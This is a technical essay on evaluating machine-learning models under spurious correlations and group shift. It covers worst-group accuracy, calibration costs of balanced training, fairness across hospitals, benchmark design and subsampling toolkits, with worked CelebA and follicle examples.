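Blond men are usually the worst group in CelebA, so many published worst-group accuracies are measured on those 180 photographs. Sagawa and colleagues reported 88.3% for group DRO with early stopping and 86.7% with a strong penalty on large weights, a difference of about three photographs. At an accuracy of 88%, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 180), or 2.4 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is nearly 5 points. Comparing two methods on the same photographs removes some of the error, but a lead of 1 or 2 points is still weak evidence that one method is better. For the smallest groups in the balanced Waterbirds test set, the standard error at the same accuracy would be only about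 1.3 points.

Balancing a test set changes average accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy on Waterbirds by that group's share of the training set. Average accuracies are comparable across papers only if the papers weight groups the same way.

The same question applies to the validation set. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* argues that even methods without group labels depend on a validation set that reflects unrealistic assumptions about the distribution shift the model will face.

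### What balancing costs if the association persists

A model trained on balanced groups can be badly wrong on natural data. In the CelebA training set, the odds of blond hair are 22,880/71,629 = 0.319 for women and 1,387/66,874 = 0.021 for men. Suppose an image is ten times likelier if the person is blond than if not, for either sex. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by ten:

- **For a woman**, the odds are 3.19, so the probability of blond hair is 3.19/4.19 = 0.76.
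- **For a man**, the odds are 0.21, so the probability is 0.21/1.21 = 0.17.

In training data with four equally large groups, the odds of being blond before seeing the hair are 1 for both sexes. A model trained on this data gives a probability of 10/11 = 0.91 for both. The model is not calibrated, because its probabilities don't match actual frequencies. Only 17% of the men it gives a probability of 0.91 are blond.

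The example assumes that each of the four groups, such as blond men, looks the same in training and in use, and that only the group sizes change. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from this assumption. If it holds, subtracting a fixed amount from the balanced model's log-odds, 1.1 for women and 3.9 for men, corrects the probabilities. The correction would fail if blond men began to look different, for example because bleached hair came into fashion.

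If the groups are equally common in deployment, the balanced model's 0.91 is right for both sexes, and 0.76 and 0.17 are wrong.

To see the effect on accuracy, suppose a model can detect only a person's sex and one clue, which 90% of blond people and 9% of other people have. The balanced model predicts "blond" whenever it detects the clue. The model trained on natural data predicts "blond" only for women with the clue, because a man with the clue is still probably not blond.

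| | Trained on natural proportions | Trained on equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, natural proportions | 93.8% | 90.9% |
| Average accuracy, equal groups | 70.3% | 90.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 90% |
| Precision for "blond", natural proportions | 76% | 64% |

The natural model never classifies a blond man as blond, but no other use of the clue gives a higher average accuracy on natural data. Low worst-group accuracy may therefore come from optimizing average accuracy with limited evidence, rather than from a fault in training.

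In this example, balancing lowers average accuracy by 3 points if the association persists and raises it by 20 points if the association disappears. If these are the only two possibilities, balancing gives higher expected accuracy when the probability that the association disappears is above about 13%. For someone more concerned about errors on blond men, balancing is worthwhile at a lower probability.

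### Worst-group accuracy and precision

Yang and colleagues found the same conflict in their comparison of 20 methods. On the datasets they show, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have higher accuracy on group-balanced data but lower worst-case precision (the precision for the label where it is lowest). They warn that a model chosen for its worst-group accuracy could be alarming in medical diagnosis.

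In the example above, the balanced model finds 90% of blond men, but it also labels 9% of the other men blond, who outnumber blond men 48 to 1. So only 17% of the men it labels blond are blond, compared with 76% of the women. This percentage, the model's precision, would be 91% for both sexes on a balanced test set, which would hide the false alarms. Precision, unlike accuracy within a group, depends on the groups' relative sizes, so researchers have to measure or calculate it for the proportions expected in use.

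Yang and colleagues call the trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision fundamental, and it is hard to avoid among models that use the same evidence and differ mainly in how readily they predict a rare label. Better evidence, however, can improve both measures. If 99% of blond people and 1% of others had the clue, the balanced model would have a worst-group accuracy of 99% and a precision of about 95% on natural data. A method that raises worst-group accuracy without lowering precision has therefore probably learned something useful about the label.

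### Should a model use the association?

Researchers disagree about whether a model should use the association between a sensitive attribute and the label. Some want to remove the association because it reflects an injustice or may not last. Others want to keep it because base rates differ and people need accurate probabilities. A third group would decide case by case, based on what causes the association.

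Suppose discrimination has lowered a group's incomes, and a bank trains a lending model on the resulting records. Using group membership may make the model's predictions more accurate, and so raise its score on a natural test set, but it also passes the disadvantage on. Some researchers therefore treat fairness as a problem of learning from biased data and performing well on unbiased data. Their ideal test set has no association between group and label, even if the deployment distribution does.

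There is also a case for testing on the real distribution. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2024) notes that a disease can be more common in one population for known physiological reasons. A doctor who reads a probability of 0.91 when the true figure is 0.17 may order needless treatment. Equal error rates don't prevent this. In the CelebA example, the balanced model has identical error rates for men and women, but its "blond" predictions are right far less often for men.

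*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2024) found a similar conflict in chest X-rays. Among models that predict whether an X-ray is free of disease, those with smaller differences in false-positive rate between groups tended to have larger differences in calibration. The correlation between the two differences was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race.

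However, a calibration measurement is only as reliable as the labels. If doctors miss more cases of a disease in one group, a model that estimates the true risk correctly will appear to overestimate that group's risk on a natural test set with the same faulty labels.

The choice of test distribution can depend on why an attribute is informative about the label. Jones and colleagues distinguish three causes: the disease may be more common in one group, it may look different between groups, or doctors may label the groups by different standards. Any of these differences can be fair or unfair, and Jones and colleagues leave that judgment to experts in the field concerned.

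They then examine fair representation learning, a family of methods that remove information about a sensitive attribute from a network's internal features. They prove that this can't be both effective and harmless if the training and test distributions are the same. The argument is short:

1. Removal is effective only if an ordinary model would have encoded the attribute. An ideal ordinary model does so only if the attribute helps to predict the label in the training data.
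2. Removal is harmless only if the attribute doesn't help to predict the label in the test data.
3. Both conditions can't hold if the two distributions are the same.

The proof idealizes ordinary training by assuming that an ERM model encodes exactly the information that is useful for the label. Its conclusion still matters in practice, because researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test data, and removing the attribute can't be expected to improve accuracy on such a split. Anyone who removes it must either expect the deployment distribution to differ from the training distribution or accept lower accuracy for the sake of fairness.

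Jones and colleagues checked this with 660 training runs on five collections of medical images. On random splits, removal left accuracy about the same or reduced it for every combination of dataset and attribute. They also created biased training sets by dropping images, altering images or changing labels in one group, and tested on the original data. Removal helped the affected group only when the bias came from altered images and a model could easily detect the attribute. It did little for groups with altered disease rates or labels. When the attribute was hard to detect, removal often reduced accuracy substantially.

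These tests treat the original datasets as unbiased, although the paper says that real datasets usually contain some bias. It also acknowledges that a proper test needs biased training data and unbiased test data, but that someone who had unbiased data could simply train on it.

### When balanced training data works

Causes also determine whether balancing the training data gives the intended result. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) studies a form of balancing that makes label and attribute independent but keeps the overall share of each. Applied to CelebA, it would set the odds of blond hair to 0.175 for both sexes. The image in the earlier example would then get a probability of 0.64 instead of the 0.91 it gets with equally sized groups. A model calibrated for one of these two kinds of balanced data is therefore not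 calibrated for the other.

They trained models on handwritten digits, with colored noise as the attribute, and on product reviews, with altered spellings of common words as the attribute. They tested each model on data where label and attribute were unrelated:

| Task | Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Association left in | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits | Balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
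| Reviews | Only the labels balanced | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews | Balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits with a second associated mark | Balanced | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits where the noise color also depends on the digit | Balanced | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well for the plain digits, where the digit determines the shapes in the image and its association with the noise color does not otherwise affect them. Adding a second mark made the method fail because balancing one attribute leaves the other associated with the label. Balancing failed completely when the noise color depended on both the digit and the attribute, since the model could no longer separate the two.

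The reviews differ because the text influences the label, which is whether readers found the review helpful. If one spelling usually occurs in helpful reviews, a review with that spelling that readers still found unhelpful is likely to be especially poor. Balancing gives more weight to such reviews, which creates a link between spelling and quality that the original data didn't have. Worst-group accuracy improved, but the balanced model was right only 58.3% of the time.

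Schrouff and colleagues also balanced CelebA. On a balanced test set, this raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4% and average accuracy from 79.1% to 83.9%. They suspect that another attribute caused the remaining gap, though they found no single attribute strongly associated with hair color in the balanced data. Their test set had 400 images, so if the four groups were equal in size, the standard error for the worst group was about 5 percentage points.

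The causal approach leads to clear recommendations in these examples because the researchers designed most of the data and knew its causes. In collected data, people may disagree about why an association exists, and they can't resolve the disagreement from the table of labels and attributes alone.

### Fairness in a new hospital

An association that holds in one hospital may not hold in another. In the 2024 medical imaging study, 28.4% of the images in one collection showed a collapsed lung, compared with 0.3% in another. If an X-ray has a pattern that is ten times as common in images with a collapsed lung as in images without one, the probability that it shows a collapsed lung is about 80% in the first collection and 3% in the second. A model that is perfectly calibrated on one collection could therefore be badly wrong on the other, even if the disease looks the same in both.

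The study trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections. On the Boston data, methods that remove demographic shortcuts could reduce differences in error rates between groups with little loss of overall performance. These gains often didn't hold on the other collections. In five of the 16 combinations of disease and attribute, fairness in Boston was negatively correlated with fairness elsewhere, and in three more the correlation was only weak. The correlation was 0.98 when the disease was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, and −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race.

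Models whose features contained less demographic information were often the fairest in new settings. This is a reason to remove that information when a model will move between hospitals, and it doesn't contradict the proof by Jones and colleagues, which concerns accuracy on an unchanged distribution. But the finding comes from comparing trained models, so it doesn't show that removing the information made them fairer. It also doesn't show that the models were calibrated at the new hospitals.

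### Tests that are too mild

A test can also understate the harm from an association. Much research on distribution shift compares models' accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on data from new sources. Models that are more accurate on the familiar data are often more accurate on the new data too, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Models trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) also often score best on the new data. Both findings are surprising if models rely on shortcuts that fail on the new data.

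In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute these findings to the benchmarks. They argue that many test sets contain no shift in spurious correlations that would harm a model relying on them. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals such reliance and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. According to an earlier version of the paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the non-causal correlation must reverse in the test data, or its signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

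A small shift between training and test data may not expose a model's reliance on a shortcut. As a simplified example, suppose one model uses only the bird and is right 88% of the time, while another uses only the background, which matches the bird in 95% of the training images. If the background matches in 90% of the test images, the background model still scores 2 points higher. The test exposes the shortcut only if the match rate falls below 88%. When backgrounds match half the time, as in the Waterbirds test set, the background model scores 38 points lower.

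Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. The audit covered image datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, according to *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Lynch and colleagues had made a similar complaint in 2023 about a WILDS dataset of satellite images, in which the labels are distributed differently in Africa and elsewhere. Its test images come from later years, but the association between region and label isn't reversed.

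These benchmarks are too mild, which can make ERM look safe and a useful method look pointless. Colored MNIST has the opposite problem, because its exaggerated association can make a method look more useful than it would be on ordinary data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) draws a similar contrast between the strong shifts in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds and the subtle ones in DomainBed. CelebA is an odd example of a strong shift, because the association is almost as strong in its official test set as in training. The shift is strong only when researchers score blond men separately, which amounts to using a test distribution of only blond men.

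The amount of training data can also affect how much harm a test reveals. In the same paper's Colored MNIST experiment, ERM trained on 500 images scored 69.0% on shifted data, 13 points below a model trained on gray images. With 2,000 images, it scored 90.0%, 3 points below.

ERM may also succeed because spurious correlations harm it less in practice, as Qiao and Low (2024) conjecture in *Understanding Domain Generalization*. They showed that wrong labels make ERM more vulnerable to spurious correlations and that specialized methods resist this effect in synthetic data, but the advantage didn't reliably appear on real benchmarks. If their conjecture is right, the mild benchmarks could be the realistic ones.

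We can't decide between these explanations from benchmark scores alone, because a test set may lack a harmful shift either by accident or because such shifts are rare. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence that averages conceal real failures. They searched widely used test sets for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse, and some of the subsets they found included more than half of the test set. A search designed to find such subsets is likely to find some, so their size and the recognizable features their images share matter more than their existence. We don't know how often a deployed model encounters such images.

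Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic, that change an association without a benchmark designer's involvement. For example, if a hospital's mix of patients changes abruptly, researchers could train a model on records from before the change and test it on records from after. The size of the shift would then be observed at a real hospital, though it would not necessarily be typical.

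## How can an evaluation be matched to the data at hand?

An evaluation matches the data at hand if its test distributions surround the table of labels and attributes that the model will probably meet in use. No public benchmark can supply that table, because it depends on where and when somebody uses the model. One way to build such an evaluation is to take these steps in order:

1. **Tabulate the labels and attributes in the available data.** Counts are better than percentages here, because they show which groups are too small to measure.
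2. **Write down the expected deployment table, with a range for each number.** For two labels and two attribute values, three numbers are enough: the share of positive labels, the share of one attribute value, and the base rate given that value.
3. **Choose or build test distributions across that range.** To compare training methods rather than finished models, vary the training distribution as well.
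4. **Add an unbiased case and an extreme case.** Kuang and colleagues recommend training on unbiased data too, because users of a debiasing method usually don't know whether their data are biased at all.
5. **Report accuracy for each group, with its count and an interval.** Averages come after that.

### A worked example

Delzer and Bender describe a medical dataset, Follicles, with 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The label is whether a follicle is still primordial or has begun to grow. The attribute is the follicle's size, which is not a valid criterion for the diagnosis.

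| | Small | Large | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 776 | 155 | 931 |
| Growing | 117 | 459 | 576 |
| Total | 893 | 614 | 1,507 |

About 75% of large follicles are growing, compared with 13% of small ones. Phi is 0.62, the bias magnitudes are 0.30 nats for large follicles and 0.20 for small ones, and the prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 is 1. The table is diagonal like a benchmark's, although nobody designed the association. Tests chosen on the assumption that collected data always have weak or sparse associations would be wrong for this dataset.

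Suppose a second laboratory expects the same shares of growing and of large follicles, but doesn't know how strongly size and growth will be correlated. It has a test set of 152 images in the proportions above. Suppose also that a classifier is right on 76 of 78 small primordial follicles, 11 of 16 large primordial ones, 7 of 12 small growing ones and 44 of 46 large growing ones.

The laboratory can use the same test set for any table by weighting each group's accuracy by the group's expected share, provided the images in each group look the same in use as in the test set. The standard error of the result is the square root of the sum over groups of share² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n, where n is the number of test images in the group.

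| Deployment table | Phi | Accuracy | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same association | 0.62 | 90.9% | 4 points |
| Half as strong | 0.31 | 86.0% | 6 points |
| No association | 0 | 81.1% | 9 points |
| Association reversed | −0.62 | 71.3% | 14 points |

The margin grows because the later rows give more weight to the two groups with the fewest images. For the worst group alone, accuracy is 58% (7 correct out of 12), with a 95% interval from about 32% to 81% by Wilson's method, which works better for small counts than the usual formula.

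Worst-group accuracy is the remaining option when nothing is known about the deployment table. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) represents this uncertainty with a radius ρ, which limits how far the group shares in use may differ from those in training. With good prior knowledge, one can choose a small ρ. An infinite ρ allows every possible table, including one in which all examples belong to the worst group. The laboratory in the example could reasonably plan for the lowest accuracy within its own range instead of worst-group accuracy.

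Jo and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the weighting. A handful of minority examples may not represent their group, so the group can look different when the model is used, even if its share was predicted correctly. In their experiments, changing only how they split the data between training and testing made the performance of established robust methods collapse.

### Borrowing the closest benchmark

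Bell and colleagues propose a shortcut for choosing a method. The user computes K, their measure of how much an association affects a model, for the new dataset. The user then finds the valid benchmark with the nearest K and adopts the method that did best there. To test this, they treated eight datasets in turn as the new one. They compared the result with choosing the method that had the best average over all benchmarks, which was always group DRO, or over valid benchmarks only, which was always resampling. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

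| New dataset | Closest benchmark | Best on average, all | Best on average, valid | Best on closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% |
| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% |
| MetaShift | Colored MNIST | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% |
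| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% |

The closest benchmark gave the best result for five of the eight datasets, counting a tie on NICO++, but most of the wins were small. On Dollar Street, the only dataset in the test that isn't one of the benchmarks, the gain over the usual practice of averaging all benchmarks was 0.6 points. The largest difference was a loss of almost 8 points on MetaShift. Averaged over the eight datasets, the closest-benchmark rule scored 71.8%, against 72.3% for the valid-benchmark average and 71.5% for the average over all benchmarks.

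The closest benchmark may not be very close to the data at hand. For example, K is 2.39 for CelebA but 1.35 for CheXpert, CelebA's nearest valid neighbor. Anyone with the attribute labels needed to compute K could instead compare a few methods directly on their own data, which is the more relevant test if the groups are large enough.

### Subsampling to a series of strengths

Researchers can create many different label-by-attribute tables from real data by selectively dropping examples. In 2017, *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* did this for text by choosing the label's base rate for one attribute value separately in the training and test sets. It kept the marginal distributions of label and attribute the same in both sets, so only the association between them changed.

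Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, provide software for such tests, mainly for clinical notes that come from more than one source. The source can become a shortcut if a model recognizes it from abbreviations or style. The toolkit sets the association with a parameter α, the ratio of the two base rates:

log α = log [P(y = 1 | source 1) / P(y = 1 | source 0)]

The logarithm is to base 10, since a value of −0.6 stands for a ratio of about 1 to 4. In their experiments, both labels and both sources are equally common, so α fixes the whole table:

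| log α | Base rate, source 1 | Base rate, source 0 | Phi | Bias magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9% | 91% | −0.82 | 0.55 |
| −0.6 | 20% | 80% | −0.60 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 67% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 91% | 9% | 0.82 | 0.55 |

Tan and colleagues trained at −0.6 and tested from −1 to 1. Most of the collected datasets have a Cramér's V of about 0.3 or less, so an evaluation for similar data should concentrate on values between −0.3 and 0.3 in both training and testing.

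Values of α are hard to compare when the labels are not balanced. In CelebA, women are blond about 12 times as often as men. This gives a log α of 1.08, which is above the toolkit's range, although phi is only 0.31. If "not blond" is the positive label instead, log α is −0.11 for the same data.

The main test, at 0.6, reverses the association. ERM's worst-group accuracy averaged 57% over three datasets with different sources. Deleting examples until label and source were unrelated raised it to 65%, and repeating examples raised it to 64%. LfF and JTT stayed at 57% and 58%. On three further datasets, where the attribute was sex, a mention of race or the genre of a text instead of the source, deletion raised worst-group accuracy from 38% to 62%. These results all come from one language model, BERT, and one strength and direction of association in training.

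Tan and colleagues also report that worst-group accuracy falls almost linearly as log α moves away from its training value, with an R² of 0.86 to 0.97 on the three source datasets. "Group" here seems to mean a source, because accuracy within a combination of label and source shouldn't depend on how common the combination is. A source's accuracy is an average over its positive and negative examples, weighted by its base rate, so it changes linearly with that rate. Much of the reported trend probably follows from this averaging, and the four accuracies by label and source would predict most of the curve, as in the follicle example.

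The direction of the shift can matter too, so a test in only one direction could miss differences in a method's effect. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023), a forerunner of the toolkit, the effect of a correction method depended on which source gained positive examples.

### What subsampling costs

Selective deletion can remove most of a dataset. Tan and colleagues kept 2,162 of 4,405 notes in their smallest dataset, 8,207 of 447,998 comments in CivilComments, and 1,697 of 16,282 notes in a dataset on hospital deaths. If a fifth of those 1,697 notes are used for testing, a test set at a log α of 1 has only about 15 notes in each of its two rare groups.

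CelebA shows how the association and the sample size change together. Suppose we want hair color to be independent of sex in the training set, with 14.9% of each sex blond, as in the whole dataset. There are only 1,387 blond men. Without duplicating images, we can therefore keep 1,387 / 0.149 ≈ 9,300 of the 68,261 men and have to drop nearly 59,000 who are not blond. To keep the ratio of women to men unchanged, we also have to drop most of the women. The same calculation gives the largest training set for other strengths, with both marginals held fixed:

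| Blond men, as a share of men | Blond women, as a share of women | Phi | Images available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 24.2% | 0.31 | 162,770 |
| 8.5% | 19.6% | 0.15 | about 39,000 |
| 14.9% | 14.9% | 0 | about 22,200 |
| 27.8% | 5.6% | −0.31 | about 11,900 |

If a model trained on the independent set (third row) does worse than one trained on the full dataset (first row), the reason could be the missing association or the 140,000 fewer images. A third training set of 22,200 images, drawn at random within each group in the original proportions, helps separate the two. Comparing it with the full dataset shows the effect of size, and comparing it with the independent set shows the effect of the association.

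Even with this control, the two sets differ in their number of blond men. The small set with the original proportions has only about 189, while the independent set has all 1,387. No experiment can avoid this difference, because weakening the association at a fixed size and with fixed marginals necessarily adds exceptions. Comparing the full dataset with the independent set holds the number of blond men constant, so that comparison is worth reporting alongside the other two. Repeating each random draw several times shows how much the results depend on which images remain. Tan and colleagues do this, and they give every method the same subset within a draw.

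This problem mainly concerns training data. When testing a finished model, weighting the groups gives the same expected accuracy as deleting images, and it uses every image.

### Generated data and collections of datasets

Generating data avoids the shortage of examples. *Bias on Demand* (Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator for tabular data, available as the Python package *BiasOnDemand*. According to *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which adapts it, the generator classifies bias by whether it is historical or comes from measurement, and by whether it affects the features or the label.

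*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) describes a similar generator for loans. The generator first draws a person's group, then a salary from a skewed distribution. It models historical bias by subtracting an amount from the salaries of one group, so that group's members really do earn less. The true label depends on whether a score exceeds a threshold. The generator then adds measurement bias as group-dependent errors in the recorded values. A user can adjust each coefficient until the simulated base rates match the expected deployment table.

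The main advantage of generated data over collected data is that the true label is known, so a user can train on distorted labels and test on correct ones. But the user can't learn from the generator which distortion affects the data at hand. *ProbLog4Fairness* points out that historical and measurement bias on the label are mathematically equivalent in Baumann and colleagues' model. The two could produce the same recorded table, although only a measurement error would make the recorded labels wrong.

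Generated data can also repeat the benchmarks' exaggeration. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) used BiasOnDemand to test fairness methods on privacy-protected data, with 30,000 rows and six configurations that covered imbalance, historical bias and measurement bias. They adjusted the parameters until the fairness metrics showed strong bias. That suits a stress test, but a realistic test needs parameters fitted to an observed or expected table.

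*fAux* (2022) takes the joint distribution of label and attribute as an input. For each example, it draws a label and an attribute value from that distribution, uses models of real datasets to generate a pattern for each, and fuses the two patterns. The fusion can place the patterns side by side, which makes them trivial to separate, or mix them thoroughly. A user can thus vary how easily a model can separate the attribute from the label without changing the distribution, which isn't possible with subsampling.

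The FairGround corpus offers real data instead, including eight ready-made collections. Two, with 5 and 22 datasets, are meant to be as diverse as possible. Three contain only datasets with permissive licenses, and three contain no two datasets from the same country. Simson and colleagues chose the diverse collections so that results for fairness methods would differ across the datasets. These collections are useful for finding conditions under which a method fails, but they were not selected to resemble a particular deployment. To match a deployment, a user could search all 136 scenarios in the corpus for ones with similar group shares, base rates and predictability of the sensitive attribute.

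### Missing and incorrect attributes

All of these steps need attribute labels, at least for the test data. If nobody recorded the attribute, labeling a random sample is a slow way to find a rare group. In CelebA, finding 100 blond men would mean checking about 11,700 random training images, but only about 1,750 images of blond people. Sampling by label takes much less labeling, but the analysis then has to weight the results by how common each label is.

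A method can also lose its advantage when some group labels are missing. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), group DRO reached 80% on blond men in CelebA with complete group labels. With some labels missing, it did about as well as ERM, which scored 45%. Testing with complete labels would therefore overstate the performance that a user with incomplete labels can expect.

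Software defaults also affect the table. FairGround fills in missing categories with a placeholder by default. If it then sorts people into a majority and a minority, those whose race is unknown can end up in the minority and be counted in its base rate.

Label errors distort results most in the rarest group, because a small fraction of a large group, if mislabeled, can make up a large share of a small group. If annotators had recorded 1% of the blond women in CelebA as men, about 230 of the 1,387 images labeled as blond men would show women. A model that was right on 50% of blond men and 90% of blond women would then appear to score 57% on blond men. Delzer and Bender note that CelebA's labels are known to be inconsistent and partly inaccurate, so the rarest group is worth checking by hand.

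### Several attributes and tiny validation sets

Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so two labels and three attributes make 16 groups. Many of these may be nearly empty. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that 99.96% of the 6,642 people with mustaches in CelebA's training set are men, which leaves about three women, and some of those may be labeling errors. Tan and colleagues expect the same problem with attributes that have hundreds of rare values, such as a patient's other illnesses, because the rarest value limits how much data remains after balancing.

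A user can test each attribute separately and add only combinations that plausibly matter and have enough examples. This leaves some failures undetected, so the report should list the combinations that had too few examples to test.

Validation sets are usually smaller than training sets, so tuning is the weakest part of many evaluations. Delzer and Bender limited most of their datasets to 800 training and 200 validation images, to imitate fields where data are scarce. In the version where 98% of the examples in each class were aligned, each minority group had eight training images and two validation images.

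With two images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one model's true accuracy on the group is 80% and another's is 60%. If their errors are independent, the better model scores higher only 46% of the time, the two tie 39% of the time, and the worse model scores higher 15% of the time. Even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 16%. By contrast, *ExMap* (2024) reports 182 blond men in CelebA's official validation set, which is enough for a margin of error of about 7 points at an accuracy of 50%.

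The best remedy is to collect more minority examples for validation, even if that leaves fewer for training. Cross-validation, which uses each example for validation in turn, would raise the count from two to ten in Delzer and Bender's setting, but ten is still very few. When no more examples are available, fixing a method's settings in advance is safer than choosing them by a validation score based on so few examples.

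### When the deployment table shifts

A deployment table can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Tan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that looks for discussions of patients' goals for their care. Some of its training notes come from palliative care specialists, who have such discussions often. If the palliative care service begins to screen all patients, the base rate in its notes falls and the classifier overestimates. If another part of the hospital opens a wing for intensive care planning, the base rate there rises and the classifier underestimates.

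They recommend measuring in advance how accuracy changes with α, then monitoring α in the incoming data to estimate current accuracy. But α depends on the true labels, which may arrive late or never. The model's own predictions are a poor substitute because they may reproduce the association from training. A hospital could instead have experts label a small random sample of notes from each source at regular intervals. With 200 notes per source and a base rate near 20%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 20% to 10% but not a drift of two or three points.

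The marginals can change at the same time, and α alone doesn't show this. If both base rates double, α stays the same while the number of positive cases doubles. It is therefore better to update the whole table and recalculate the expected accuracy from the group results. New group results are also needed if the notes themselves change, for example after a hospital adopts a new template.
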